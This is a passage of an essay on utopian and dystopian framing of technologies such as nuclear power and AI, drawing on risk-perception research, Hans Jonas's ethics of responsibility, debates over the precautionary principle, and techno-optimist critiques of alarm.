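# Utopian promises, dystopian warnings and public responses to powerful technology

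## Promise, warning and the study of public reactions to risk

Companies, engineers and governments often introduce a powerful new technology to the public as the start of a better world, and critics often answer that it will ruin or enslave people. Nuclear power, genetic engineering and artificial intelligence (AI) have all been described in both ways. Philosophers ask which way of speaking is right, while psychologists measure how each affects an audience. Both use the idea of framing, which means selecting and stressing some aspects of a subject so that an audience judges it in a certain way.

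Utopian framing presents a technology mainly as the way to a far better world, and omits or plays down its costs. Dystopian framing presents a technology mainly as the way to ruin or domination. The rhetoric of alarm is speech or writing that stresses the danger of a technology in order to prompt action. The term applies whether or not the danger is real.

Take an invented AI system that reads breast scans for a hospital. An enthusiast might describe it like this:

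> The system finds 90 of every 100 breast cancers, five more than two radiologists working together found. It reads a week's scans in a night, and half the hospital's radiologists no longer have to spend their days on screening. Its makers cannot yet fully explain its findings, but the results are clear. Medicine is about to end late diagnosis.

A critic with the same facts might write:

> The system misses one breast cancer in ten, and its makers cannot fully explain its decisions. It has already taken screening work away from half the hospital's radiologists. It assesses a week's patients in a single night, yet it finds only five extra cancers in every hundred. Medicine is about to let a machine that nobody understands make life-and-death decisions.

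The writers use the same facts but differ in how they order them and how much space they give each one. Each writer ends with a forecast that the facts do not establish.

Hopeful and fearful stories about technology are both old. Hughes and Eisikovits (2022), in *The Post-Dystopian Technorealism of Ted Chiang*, begin their history of the hopeful stories with Francis Bacon's *New Atlantis* (1626), in which an island's devotion to science brings it wealth and good morals. Mary Shelley's *Frankenstein* (1818) gave the fearful stories their best-known image, a man whose living creation turns on him. In Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920), the source of the word "robot", artificial workers rise up and destroy humanity. According to Hughes and Eisikovits, the hopeful stories were more popular until the twentieth century, when speculative fiction darkened. They also caution that neither philosophers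 nor novelists have ever been typical of their time, so a history of books is a weak guide to what the public thought.

### Two kinds of framing

Researchers use "framing" to mean two different things. One is equivalence framing, in which a speaker states the same fact in two logically equivalent ways. A surgeon can tell a patient that 90 percent of people survive an operation or that 10 percent die of it. In the scanner paragraphs, "finds 90 of every 100" and "misses one in ten" are also equivalent. Someone who reasons consistently should make the same decision under either wording, but many people do not. Financial advisers and hospital managers also chose differently when the wording of a risky choice from their own line of work changed from gains to losses.

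In emphasis framing, a speaker picks different facts or gives the same facts different weight. Because the audience is then weighing different considerations, a change of mind is not by itself a sign of bad reasoning. For example, a patient who hears only about missed cancers has good reason to worry more than one who hears only about extra cancers found.

Most utopian and dystopian talk about technology is emphasis framing, which stresses some considerations over others. Experiments that describe the same outcome as either a survival rate or a death rate are therefore a poor guide to it, and anyone who objects to a slanted account has to show what the speaker left out or played down.

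### Dread and the unfamiliar

Some hazards frighten people far more than their death tolls would suggest. To find out why, the psychologist Paul Slovic and his colleagues asked people to rate many hazards on numerical scales, including how risky each one is, how well they know it, how much they dread it, and whether people are exposed to it by choice. Slovic reviewed the results of this method, called the psychometric approach, in *Perception of risk* (1987).

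Two groups of qualities stood out. The first centres on dread and includes lack of control, the potential for catastrophe, and an unfair spread of risks and benefits. The second centres on unfamiliarity and covers hazards that are new, unobservable, slow to cause harm, or poorly understood by science. Nuclear power is high on both, and lay people rate its risk well above the level its expected deaths would suggest. In one comparison of 25 activities and technologies for which the researchers had estimates of yearly deaths, experts' risk ratings followed the estimates so closely that they seem to have taken "risk" to mean "deaths per year", while lay ratings followed the estimates only moderately.

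The technical measure of risk that experts use includes a value judgment, so the public is not necessarily mistaken when it disagrees with them. The measure multiplies the probability of a harm by its size, so a technology that kills ten people every year scores the same as one with a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of killing ten thousand. Most people do not see these as equally bad, and arithmetic alone cannot show that they should.

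The philosopher Sabine Roeser argues in an essay for The Philosophers' Magazine that fear, indignation and sympathy can alert people to moral features of a risk that a death count leaves out, such as who bears the risk and whether anyone consulted them. She says governments can fall into a "technocratic pitfall", where they ignore public emotion and defer to experts' calculations, or a "populist pitfall", where they let public emotion settle the matter. Her example of the second is Germany's decision to abandon nuclear energy after the Fukushima accident of 2011. She wants citizens and experts to discuss the emotions and the reasons behind them. That seems right for the moral questions, but it doesn't settle the factual ones. A person may rightly resent not being consulted about a reactor and still badly misjudge the odds of a meltdown.

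### The affect heuristic

The more useful people think a technology is, the safer they think it is. Among the technologies people actually use, however, risk and benefit should rise together if they are related at all, because few people put up with a dangerous technology that brings them little. Finucane, Alhakami and colleagues (2000), in *The Affect Heuristic in Judgments of Risks and Benefits*, proposed that people use a heuristic, or mental short cut, deriving both judgments from a general good or bad feeling about the technology, called "affect".

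If they are right, reading only about a technology's benefits should change what people think about its risks. The researchers had 219 students at the University of Oregon rate the risks and benefits of nuclear power, natural gas and food preservatives on ten-point scales. (The paper also gives the number as 213, but its four groups add up to 219.) Each student then read a short text on each technology. One group read that the risks were high, another that they were low, a third that the benefits were high and a fourth that they were low. The instructions explained that the texts would cover only risks or only benefits. Everyone then rated the three technologies again. A student who had read only about the benefits of nuclear power had learned nothing new about its risks, so a purely analytical reader would not have changed the risk rating.

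After reading about high benefits, the students on average rated the risk lower for all three technologies. Information about risk also affected ratings of benefit. A text on nuclear power's safety record lowered its average risk rating from 7.48 to 6.61 and raised its benefit rating from 5.25 to 6.02.

The averages obscure the fact that the texts moved the targeted rating in only half of the 657 attempts. In those attempts, the other rating moved in the predicted direction 45 percent of the time, stayed the same 31 percent of the time and moved in the opposite direction 23 percent of the time.

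*Risky Therefore Not Beneficial* (Efendic, Chandrashekar and colleagues, 2022) repeated the experiment with 1,552 people in the United States and Britain, using a stricter statistical method. The results supported three of the four predictions.

| What the text stressed | Rating it did not mention | Predicted change | Average change found by Efendic and colleagues, in points out of ten |
|---|---|---|---|
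| High benefit | Risk | Down | −0.62 |
| Low benefit | Risk | Up | −0.14 |
| High risk | Benefit | Down | −1.01 |
| Low risk | Benefit | Up | +0.74 |

Praising a technology makes it look safer, and warning about it makes it look less useful, but belittling its benefits does not make it look dangerous. The shifts are modest, about a point at most, and neither experiment shows that feelings cause them. Efendic and colleagues point out that ordinary inference could produce the same pattern, or that people may hear "risky" as "bad" and "beneficial" as "good".

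Whatever the cause, a company that talks only about the diseases its product will cure also makes the product look safer, without making any safety claim that anyone could check.

### How a small event becomes a large one

The students in Oregon read their information directly, but most people hear about a hazard from journalists, officials and neighbors, who each pass on only part of the story. In *The Social Amplification of Risk*, Kasperson, Renn and colleagues (1988) modeled this process to explain why events that experts rate as minor sometimes set off enormous public reactions. They borrowed an idea from communications theory, in which every transmitter strengthens some signals, weakens others and sends on a new message.

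The chain starts with an event, such as an accident, a leak or a report of contamination. News of it reaches "amplification stations", which include the scientists who assess the risk, the agency in charge, the news media, activist groups and circles of friends. People at each station go through roughly the same steps. They filter the information and work out what it means. They draw conclusions, often by mental shortcuts, and attach values to them. Then they discuss them with their peers, decide whether to tolerate the risk or fight it, and act on that decision.

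The media can increase public concern about a risk in several ways. Heavy coverage, even when accurate, can raise concern because repetition keeps one hazard in view and crowds out others. Public disputes between experts can give the impression that nobody understands the danger. Dramatic headlines can also raise concern, as can symbols such as the mushroom cloud, which comes to mind when people hear about nuclear energy of any kind.

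The public response to an event depends heavily on whether people see it as a sign of worse to come. A train crash that kills many people may get little attention beyond the families and friends of the dead, because trains and their dangers are familiar. A small accident in a reactor or a genetics laboratory can suggest that the people in charge have lost control and that worse is coming. Political groups take up the issue, and a place or an industry may become stigmatized. Regulators then tighten rules, insurers raise premiums, customers stay away, and trust in the authorities falls. Other people see these reactions and respond in turn, spreading the effects outward in a process that Kasperson and colleagues compare to ripples from a stone dropped in a pond.

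Their main example is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. The radiation it released was unlikely to kill anyone. But reports during the accident that a hydrogen bubble might blow the head off the reactor within two days spread fear around the plant and around the world. The accident devastated the company that owned the plant. Regulation became stricter, opposition to nuclear power grew, and reactors in many countries ran less. A public reaction can also add to the physical danger that provoked it. After the accident, operators shut down and restarted their plants more often for safety checks, although shutdown and restart are the riskiest phases of a reactor's operation.

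The model's developers deny that there is a "true" risk for society to distort, although the word "amplification" suggests one. They think a strong public response sometimes corrects an expert assessment that left too much out. Still, they choose their cases by the gap between expert ratings and public concern, which makes the expert ratings the baseline even though the model cannot determine who is right. They called the framework "fledgling" and did not claim that it could predict which events would be amplified.

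Later work supports parts of this account. *Social Amplification of Risk: The Media and Public Response* reports a study of 128 hazard events, which found that social processes do much to shape the damage that follows, but that amplification also varies systematically with the characteristics of the hazard and the event. Jagiello and Hills (2018) describe an experiment in which people passed information about a controversial topic along a chain, and the risk came to sound greater as the information was retold.

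### Hazards that people ignore

The same process can also reduce public concern about a risk, which Kasperson and colleagues call attenuation. Their examples are radon gas in houses, smoking, driving without a seat belt and the carcinogenic aflatoxins in peanut butter, all well-documented dangers that caused little public alarm in the 1980s.

Most people are apathetic about most risks, so warnings usually meet with indifference. For almost any hazard, most people think they are less exposed than the average person. Information alone does little to change this. What householders know about radon, for example, has almost no bearing on whether they test for it. Once people are worried, however, they are very hard to calm. Reactions also depend heavily on who imposes the risk. People fear pesticide residues in the food they buy but use too much pesticide in their own gardens. The familiar picture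 of a public that panics over technology therefore fits only some hazards, and the strength of the public's reaction is not evidence of how large the danger is.

### Three positions and what divides them

The philosopher Hans Jonas argued that fear deserves priority, because imagining a loss teaches people what they value and must protect. The policy analyst Adam Thierer and other critics of alarm answer that it does more harm than good. Don Ihde, a philosopher of technology, rejected both utopian and dystopian views, and thought much talk about technology reflected a wish for benefits without trade-offs.

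Some of this disagreement is about values, and experiments can't resolve it. But the three positions also rest on claims that evidence can test. Do unkept promises make people cynical about those who speak for a technology? Does fear move people to act, or does it leave them helpless? What did scientists achieve when they warned about earlier technologies? And does talk of an AI catastrophe draw attention away from the harm AI is already doing?

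## Jonas's case for listening to fear

Hans Jonas (1903–1993) grew up in a Jewish family in Germany, studied with Martin Heidegger, and emigrated after the Nazis came to power. He returned as a soldier in the British army and learned that the Nazis had murdered his mother at Auschwitz. *La sabiduría del temor* (Coronel Tarancón, 2023) suggests that this history helps explain Jonas's later work. Fear of a loss can be rational even if the person suffers the loss anyway.

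Jonas published his best-known book, *The Imperative of Responsibility*, in German in 1979 and in English in 1984. It reached readers far outside philosophy, partly because the West German chancellor, Helmut Schmidt, named it as his holiday reading. Jonas argues in the book that when humanity itself is at stake, a forecast of disaster deserves more weight than a forecast of bliss.

### The longer reach of human action

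The argument starts from a claim about history that Jonas had already made in a 1972 lecture, *Technology and Responsibility*. People in the past could ruin each other and their cities, but they could not damage nature as a whole, so they had no reason to feel responsible for it. Jonas quotes a chorus from Sophocles' *Antigone* that marvels at how human beings cross the sea, plough the earth and trap birds and fish. The chorus takes for granted that ploughing never wears out the earth and fishing never empties the sea.

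Older moral rules suited that situation. "Love thy neighbor as thyself" concerns people who live at the same time and deal with each other. Following it takes good will and some experience of life, but no science. Nobody blamed a person whose well-meant and well-considered act had bad effects a century later.

Jonas says modern technology has broken these limits. Its effects spread over the whole planet, last for generations and often cannot be reversed. They also accumulate, so each generation acts in conditions that earlier ones have changed, which makes past experience a poor guide. The actions that matter most are collective, so he addresses his ethics more to public policy than to private conduct.

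Technology can now also change human beings themselves. Jonas argues that if medicine abolished death, people would have to stop having children, and the world would lose those who see it for the first time. He also worries about drugs and brain implants that control behavior. Doctors might first use them to relieve patients' distress, but later to make difficult people easier for society to manage, or drug schoolchildren to make them learn. Genetic redesign is the most ambitious case, because someone would have to decide what future people should be like.

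Jonas argues that our power to act has outgrown our ability to foresee the results, and that this ignorance is itself a reason for restraint. He doesn't claim to have settled these cases.

Jonas draws too sharp a contrast with the past. Ancient peoples stripped hillsides of forest and hunted animals to extinction, so human beings could do lasting damage long before modern industry. But Jonas needs only the narrower claim that some actions can now end human life or change it beyond recognition, which has been hard to deny since the invention of nuclear weapons.

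### A duty to the future

Kant told people to act only on a rule they could consistently will everyone to follow. Jonas thinks this test cannot protect the future, because a person can will without contradiction that humanity should one day end, or that people alive now should be happy even if later generations suffer for it. He therefore proposes a new imperative, whose plainest wording is "Do not compromise the conditions for an indefinite continuation of humanity on earth."

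Jonas wants human life to remain "genuine" as well as to survive. His example is Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World*, a novel about a society that engineers its members to be content. Jonas says their failure to protest would be "the gravest accusation" (quoted in the Claremont Review of Books review), even though people with no complaint might not seem to have been wronged. He cares less about future people's happiness than about their capacity to take responsibility. Readers who think only well-being matters will disagree.

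Another objection is that people who don't yet exist cannot have rights. Jonas answers with the example of a newborn, whose helplessness obliges whoever can care for it to do so, even if no one has made a promise or a bargain. The Center for Humans and Nature's *Life and the Ethics of Responsibility* explains how he extends this model to all life. Every organism strives to go on existing, so nature contains purposes. Jonas holds that having purposes is good in itself, and that whoever has power over something good and vulnerable is responsible for it.

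The example of the newborn proves less than Jonas needs. The newborn already exists, and a duty to feed it does not imply a duty to ensure that there will be more newborns. Jonas fills this gap with the axiom that it is better for purposes to exist than not. *Hans Jonas's Noble 'Heuristics of Fear'* (Dinneen, 2014) draws attention to an endnote in which Jonas admits that the axiom "exploits a spontaneous preference" for one of two logically possible views. He is therefore relying on an intuition that most people share, without proving it. This does little to weaken his practical rules, because anyone who already thinks human extinction would be a catastrophe can accept them without his philosophy of nature.

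### What fear can teach

Jonas calls his method the heuristics of fear. A heuristic here is a way of discovering something, not a mental shortcut like the affect heuristic. People often find out what they value only when they are about to lose it. For example, someone may never have thought about whether children should be free to misbehave until she reads of a plan to make all children docile with a drug. She recoils, and on reflection finds that she values their ability to refuse.

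A threat only has to be possible for people to learn a principle from imagining it. Readers can learn something about freedom from *Brave New World* even if no such society ever exists, because the novel only illustrates the principle. But deciding what to permit, such as whether to ban a drug, requires knowing how likely the feared result is. Jonas does not always distinguish between imagining a threat to learn a principle and imagining it to decide what to permit.

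Recoil can also mislead. Many people were horrified by the idea of "test-tube babies" in the 1970s but later came to see in vitro fertilization as ordinary medicine. Jonas allows for this in part by calling the heuristics of fear a useful "first word" in the search for the good, but not the last. Fear can prompt people to ask what is at risk, but they have to reason their way to an answer.

Two duties follow. People must first use science and imagination to form an idea of the distant effects of what they are doing, and then they must let that idea move them. Thomas Hobbes built his political theory on the fear of violent death, which people feel without effort. The misery of someone born in three hundred years arouses no such feeling, so Jonas thinks we have to cultivate it, which is why the second duty is necessary.

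Jonas had changed his mind since his 1972 lecture, where he said that fear could deal with nearby dangers but not distant ones, and that perhaps only a sense of the sacred could restrain people when the danger was distant. He also thought that modern science had destroyed that sense, and he admitted he was stuck. In 1979 he recommended a secular substitute for the sacred, a fear on behalf of others that people choose to learn. He did not want this fear to paralyze them. Franzini Tibaldeo (2015) stresses in *The Heuristics of Fear* that it should lead to what Jonas calls the courage of responsibility.

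The philosopher Adam Briggle has applied the second duty to the way scientists talk about climate change. In *Fear Mongering & Fact Mongering* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2018), he accepts that speakers can stir up too much fear, but says they can also stir up too little by presenting one reassuring set of facts as *the* facts. One of his examples is the policy analyst Roger Pielke Jr., who told a US House committee in 2017 that there was little evidence of more extreme weather. Pielke then proposed a modest carbon tax, which the committee members laughed off. Briggle does not dispute Pielke's facts but objects to the emphasis, which left a willing audience with no reason to act. The example shows that a speaker who avoids fear is also framing the subject, but neither Briggle nor Jonas offers a way to measure the right amount of fear.

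### Why the bad forecast comes first

We can't reliably predict technology's distant effects, so Jonas proposes a rule for acting under that uncertainty. We should listen more to the prophecy of doom, he argues, than to the prophecy of bliss.

Jonas defends the rule partly by comparing technology with evolution. Evolution works through countless small changes and can survive many failures, while engineers make large changes quickly, on a single planet, and leave little time to notice a mistake. People are free to choose whether to start using a technology, but once an economy depends on it, each later step becomes harder to refuse. They are also risking an inheritance that evolution took an immense time to produce, which includes the capacity to judge whether a change is an improvement.

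Jonas admits that his emphasis on fear is one-sided, and he defends it with Aristotle's advice to lean away from the fault to which one is more inclined. He says that some earlier times needed more hope and daring, but his own did not. His rule therefore depends on which fault the audience is inclined to. Where people already dread a technology more than the evidence warrants, as Slovic's work suggests many do with nuclear power, Aristotle's advice would favor encouraging them.

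Jonas expected people to mock those who raised alarms, and he gave them a defense in advance:

> The prophecy of doom is made to avert its coming.

Jonas adds that it would be deeply unjust to ridicule the alarmists because things turned out well, since "to have been wrong may be their merit." A self-defeating warning prompts people to prevent the harm it predicts, so it looks false afterward.

A false alarm and a successful warning both end without a disaster, so the alarmist can claim credit either way. Telling them apart requires knowing what people did because of the warning and what would have happened if they had done nothing, which historians can sometimes find out. Jonas's defense shows that a failed prophecy is not necessarily foolish, but it does not show that any particular prophet was right.

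The political theorist Caroline Ashcroft is harsher in the Blog of the APA's *'Totalitarian' Technologies and the Transformation of the Political World* (2026). She counts Jonas among a group of Cold War thinkers who believed that modern technology was totalitarian by nature, and she observes that politics has not become totalitarian as they predicted. Nobody has shown that their books prevented it. But in 1979 Jonas was most concerned about the slow ruin of the environment, and her criticism does not address that forecast.

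### The quarrel with Bloch over utopia

Jonas's German title, *Das Prinzip Verantwortung* ("the principle of responsibility"), answers *The Principle of Hope*, by the Marxist philosopher Ernst Bloch. Bloch wrote much of that book as a refugee in the United States and published its three volumes between 1954 and 1959. In his preface he says that recent history had taught people fear all too easily, and that the task now was to learn hope.

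By hope, Bloch means the way human beings always reach toward something they lack, not cheerfulness. He looks for traces of it in daydreams, fairy tales, music, architecture and political movements. He thinks people's wishes contain a kind of knowledge because they point to possibilities that the world has not yet realized. He separates abstract utopias, which are wishes that ignore real conditions, from concrete ones, which build on tendencies already at work. Hope for a concrete utopia can fail, he says, because hope that couldn't fail would be confidence.

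This is a serious challenge to the heuristics of fear. People can learn what they value by fearing its loss, but those with little worth keeping learn much less this way. An enslaved worker in 1800 would have learned more about freedom from imagining it than from fearing the loss of the life he had. Bloch also had an answer to the charge that utopians want to conquer nature. He hoped for an "alliance technology" that would work with natural processes rather than simply exploit them.

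Jonas thinks the earthly paradise is physically impossible. Giving everyone the living standards of rich countries would either use up the fossil fuels or require so much nuclear power that its heat would disturb the climate. A much smaller population might avoid this, but only fanatics would take the measures needed to reduce it that far. Cheap solar power has since weakened his argument about fuel, but not his wider point that material wants can outgrow what the planet supplies.

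Jonas's second argument concerns work. Bloch imagined that machines would take over all drudgery, until a person's job and hobby became the same thing. According to the Claremont Review of Books, Jonas sees three problems with this. A hobby that becomes a duty is no longer spontaneous. The authorities would have to supervise it, so it would no longer be free. Worst of all, it would no longer be real, because nothing would depend on whether people did it well or at all, and knowing this would take away some of their dignity.

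Both arguments rest on a disagreement about human nature. Bloch thought the true human being had not yet appeared. Jonas replied that people have always been fully human, in both their greatness and their wretchedness, and he feared that anyone waiting for better human beings would treat the present ones as raw material.

Franzini Tibaldeo reports that Jonas later admitted he had been too harsh on Bloch, and says Jonas had feared what political movements might make of Bloch's philosophy. The admission seems right, because Jonas's arguments count heavily against a finished paradise but much less against the modest, revisable hopes that Bloch called concrete. Jonas wrote that hope is a condition for action, but he could not accept a hope for which someone would gamble everything.

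### A bet that Jonas forbids

Suppose a new technology has a 99 percent chance of bringing a benefit worth +100 and a 1 percent chance of a loss of −5,000. Its expected value, the sum of the outcomes each multiplied by its probability, is (0.99 × 100) + (0.01 × −5,000) = 99 − 50 = +49. An investor who could make hundreds of small bets on these terms would probably come out well ahead.

If the loss of 5,000 stands for the end of humanity, Jonas forbids the bet. His rule is that nobody may ever stake the existence or the essence of humanity as a whole in a gamble. A good average return is of little use to a gambler who cannot play again after losing. Jonas also denies that extinction can be measured on the same scale as the prize. If it could, a prize of more than 5,000 would justify tossing a coin for the survival of the species, and he thinks no prize could justify that.

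He reaches the rule by asking what people may stake on behalf of others. Almost every action puts someone else at some risk, so he cannot forbid that altogether. He is much stricter about staking everything that others have. In an extract in the University of Vienna's *Hans Jonas (1903-1993)*, a set of teaching texts, he sometimes allows even this to avert the greatest evil, but never to bring about the greatest good. In his view, great technological ventures do not qualify for this exception, because they aim to improve on what people already have, not to rescue them. Even to avert the greatest evil, he does not allow anyone to stake the existence of humanity as a whole. He says that humanity has no right to suicide, though an individual perhaps does.

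Dinneen reports that scholars generally credit Jonas with the theoretical foundation of the precautionary principle, although he never used the term. The principle holds that serious possible harm can justify restraint before anyone has proven the harm. Under the mild version in the 1992 Rio Declaration, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against a threat of serious or irreversible damage. Stronger versions forbid a technology until its makers have shown that it is safe.

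In *Laws of Fear* (2005), the American legal scholar Cass Sunstein made the best-known objection to strong versions of the precautionary principle. He argues that they give no guidance, because every option carries risks. A country that forbids nuclear power as a precaution may burn more coal, which also kills people. One that bans the insecticide DDT may see more malaria. If possible harm is enough to forbid an action, it is also enough to forbid these bans. Sunstein argues that the principle seems to give guidance only because people notice some of the risks and overlook the others. One reason is probability neglect, the habit of reacting to how bad an outcome would be while ignoring how likely it is.

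Changing the bet shows how the objection applies to Jonas. In 1994 the astronomers Carl Sagan and Steven Ostro pointed out that a system able to push an asteroid away from Earth could also push one toward it. In the changed bet, which uses invented numbers far above the real ones, the system has a 1 percent chance of ending humanity through misuse, and an asteroid has a 1 percent chance of doing so if nobody builds the system. Building it removes the asteroid danger and brings other benefits, worth +100.

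| Choice | 99 percent chance | 1 percent chance | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take the bet | +100 | −5,000 | +49 |
| Refuse, with no other danger | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Refuse, with a danger that only the technology removes | 0 | −5,000 | −50 |

In the original bet, Jonas could keep humanity safe by refusing. Now taking the bet and refusing it each carry a 1 percent chance of extinction, so a principle that forbids any choice with such a risk forbids both and leaves no alternative. However, the objection works only if the technology removes an existing danger. If building it left the asteroid threat in place, the total risk would rise to almost 2 percent, and Jonas could simply refuse.

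Treating extinction as an infinite loss makes the difficulty worse. Every choice that carries some chance of extinction then has an expected value of minus infinity, so a one-in-a-billion risk rates no better than a one-in-two risk. It would be more sensible to choose whatever makes extinction least likely, and to consider other benefits only when two choices carry the same risk of extinction. In the changed bet, this rule breaks the tie in favor of building. But following it would also mean giving up any benefit, however large, to avoid the tiniest increase in risk, and it relies on probabilities that Jonas thought we usually don't have.

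One reply to Sunstein is to set a plausibility threshold, counting a danger only if there is some scientific reason to take it seriously. This excludes invented dangers, which anyone could otherwise use to block anything. It doesn't help when both dangers are plausible, as in the asteroid case.

Another reply limits the principle to catastrophic or irreversible harms. Sunstein himself accepts such a principle for catastrophes whose probability nobody can estimate. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner argues in *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006) that people should plan for the worst case when they lack reliable probabilities, some possible outcomes are unacceptable, and they care little about the extra gains they would give up. Jonas's rule is already narrow in this way because it covers only the existence and essence of humanity. Everyday choices between one pesticide and another, which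 trouble the broader principle, hardly affect his rule.

Jonas also cannot easily argue that building the dangerous system gambles with humanity, whereas refusing to build it only leaves humanity exposed to a natural danger such as an asteroid. He bases his account of responsibility on a parent's duty to a helpless infant, and a parent who lets the infant starve is as guilty as one who harms it.

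Jonas's best answer is to distinguish technologies that prevent a catastrophe from those that improve people's lives. Most of the technologies he had in mind promised longer lives or greater comfort, and refusing them would not have endangered the species. Where a technology might prevent a catastrophe, people cannot decide by his rule alone and must estimate which danger is greater. They will also disagree about which kind of technology they are dealing with. People who worry about the climate and people who worry about radiation, for example, disagree about whether nuclear power is a rescue or a luxury.

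### The charge of authoritarianism

Jonas doubted that democracies could make the sacrifices he thought necessary. Elected governments answer to the living, and the unborn, he wrote in 1972, have "no lobby". In the later book he compares capitalism and Marxism as ways to avert ecological disaster and finds that communist governments have advantages in theory. They can plan for needs rather than profit and impose unpopular measures, and they preach frugality. He writes of a "well-intentioned, well-informed tyranny possessed of the right insights".

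In Plato's *Republic*, the rulers tell the citizens a "noble lie", a myth that keeps the city united. Jonas also wonders whether leaders might have to deceive people in a similar way, using fear to move them to austerity while seeming to offer them hope.

These pages have drawn strong criticism. The historian Richard Wolin pointed to Jonas's readiness to consider a benign tyranny. The political theorist Kerry Whiteside accused Jonas of comparing real democracies with an imaginary communist state. Marianna Gensabella Furnari found the noble lie self-contradictory, because it is an attempt to coerce people into a responsibility that has to come from freedom.

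Jonas's defenders point out that he went on to examine actual communist states and found that they too worshipped growth and technology. He also suggested that telling the lie might underestimate people, and that "the grim truth" might inspire the many as well as the few. Franzini Tibaldeo calls the talk of tyranny a provocation, meant to show what we must avoid. Dinneen goes further and reads those pages as an exercise in the heuristics of fear. On this reading, Jonas describes the dictatorship that an ecological collapse might bring because he hopes to persuade his readers to live more modestly while they still have a choice.

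Dinneen's reading fits much of the text, but if Jonas described tyranny to frighten his readers into moderation, they may wonder which of his other warnings he meant literally. Even on this reading, Jonas still said that the solution must come "freely if possible, compelled if necessary." It seems fairest to say that he preferred freedom, thought it might fail, and never explained who would decide that it had failed or how anyone could remove a tyrant who lacked the right insights.

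Coronel Tarancón thinks the underlying problem is real. He calls it the eco-authoritarian dilemma, in which voters will not tolerate the measures that the environment requires. He argues that a scientifically realistic picture of the catastrophe could make those measures acceptable as the lesser evil, and he distinguishes this rational fear from a paranoid kind that feeds authoritarian politics. Presenting a realistic picture is more democratic than telling a noble lie, because citizens can check the science themselves or listen to those who dispute it. But it also depends on their trust in whoever presents it, and a leader who followed the advice about useful lies would destroy that trust as soon as someone exposed him.

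### Anders and Dupuy

From the 1950s on, Günther Anders (1902–1992), a philosopher who had been a fellow student of Jonas, wrote about nuclear weapons. He thought the failure lay instead in people's inability to imagine or feel the effects of what they can now make, which he called the Promethean gap. In his illustration, a person can kill thousands, picture perhaps ten of the dead, and mourn one at most. He saw this as the reverse of the utopians' problem, since they cannot build the world they dream of.

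Jonas assumed that people would fear nuclear war without being taught to, since everyone dreads a violent death. He thought they had to learn to fear slow and distant dangers. Anders argued that even the bomb did not frighten people enough. He attributed this to the size of the harm more than its distance in time, so a catastrophe tomorrow morning could leave people as calm as one three centuries away. He asked people to stretch their imagination deliberately, to have the courage to be afraid, and to frighten their neighbors as well. Like Jonas, he wanted people to fear for the world and for later generations, and he wanted that fear to drive them into the streets rather than under cover.

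Anders also retold the story of Noah. Nobody listens to Noah's warnings, so he puts on mourning clothes and goes into the city. When people ask who has died, he answers that they have, and that it happened tomorrow. He has come today because the day after tomorrow nobody will be left to mourn them. That evening a carpenter comes to his door and offers to help build the ark, so that the story may become false.

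The French philosopher Jean-Pierre Dupuy often repeats this parable and built a theory on it in *Pour un catastrophisme éclairé* (2002), whose title means roughly "for an enlightened doomsaying". Jonas thought that we know and feel too little about the future, whereas Dupuy thinks that in many cases we know enough but do not believe what we know. He borrows an example from Henri Bergson, who recalled that before 1914 a great war had seemed to him both probable and impossible. If disbelief is the problem, precaution addresses the wrong one, because more research will not make people believe.

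Dupuy's remedy is to treat the catastrophe as a fixed fact about the future and reason backward from it. He takes the idea from economic planning, in which a government planner announces a future attractive and credible enough that people act to bring it about. The enlightened doomsayer also announces a credible future, but one repulsive enough that people act to prevent it.

A prophecy of doom differs from a plan because it succeeds by not coming true, and anyone who expects it to succeed has no reason to believe in the doom. Dupuy tries to avoid this problem by leaving the future slightly uncertain. On his account, the catastrophe is our destiny, but an accident might spare us, or might strike even if we do everything right. He thinks nuclear deterrence has worked this way, and that the permanent possibility of the weapons escaping their control kept the superpowers careful more than the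 threat of deliberate retaliation did.

Jonas gives extra weight to the possibility that a bad forecast is right, but Dupuy goes much further and asks us to treat it as almost certain. People who truly believed that might give up instead of trying to prevent the catastrophe. Dupuy's method also doesn't solve Sunstein's problem. When using a technology threatens one catastrophe and refusing it threatens another, someone still has to decide which to regard as our destiny.

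## The case against alarm

Jonas thought people could do without most of the improvements that new technology offers. Critics of alarm reply that some people die waiting for those improvements. If fear of a new technique delays a cancer drug by two years, the deaths caused by the delay matter as much as any the drug might have caused, but the patients' families will never know that the delay killed them. Drug regulators know that they can expect to face the victims of a harmful drug at a public hearing if they approve it, but that nobody can identify the people who died because a good drug was approved too late.

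### What delay would cost

In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023), the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen writes that any slowing of AI will cost lives, and he calls the deaths that AI could have prevented "a form of murder". He reasons that economic growth can come only from more people, more natural resources or better technology. Populations in rich countries are shrinking and resources are limited, so he concludes that only technology can keep growth going. He thinks technology can solve any material problem, including those it causes.

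Andreessen expects physical goods to become as cheap as pencils once intelligence and energy cost almost nothing. He wants everyone to use a thousand times as much energy as people in rich countries use now, and he thinks the population could easily grow to 50 billion before it spreads to other planets.

Andreessen says he is not a utopian, because he takes people as they are and expects change to come in small steps. Meyer (2023) rejects this denial in *Marc Andreessen’s ‘Techno-Optimist Manifesto’ is both political and utopian, despite his denials*, and it is hard to reconcile with the manifesto. For example, Andreessen concedes that machines take some choices away from people, but immediately adds that abundance more than makes up for it.

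He also offers no argument that AI is safe. He says a "demoralization campaign" has lasted six decades under names that include "existential risk", "tech ethics" and the precautionary principle, and he promises to explain to the people it has captured that their fears are unwarranted. He claims that the principle's inventors wanted to stop civilian nuclear power, but historians usually trace it to West German air pollution policy in the 1970s.

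"Murder" is the wrong word for deaths caused by delaying a technology. Someone who votes for a delay because she thinks the technology may kill people is trying to save lives, even if she is mistaken. If she is guilty of the deaths that follow, then a company that rushes out a dangerous product is guilty too, which Andreessen, whose firm invests in AI companies, doesn't mention. But deaths from delay are real, and anyone who proposes a delay should count them.

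In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei makes a more careful case for similar benefits. He runs the AI company Anthropic, so he too has a commercial interest in the subject. He assumes companies will build AI equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" and asks what would still limit it. In biology, for example, experiments on cells can take days or weeks and trials on people can take years, however clever the experimenter.

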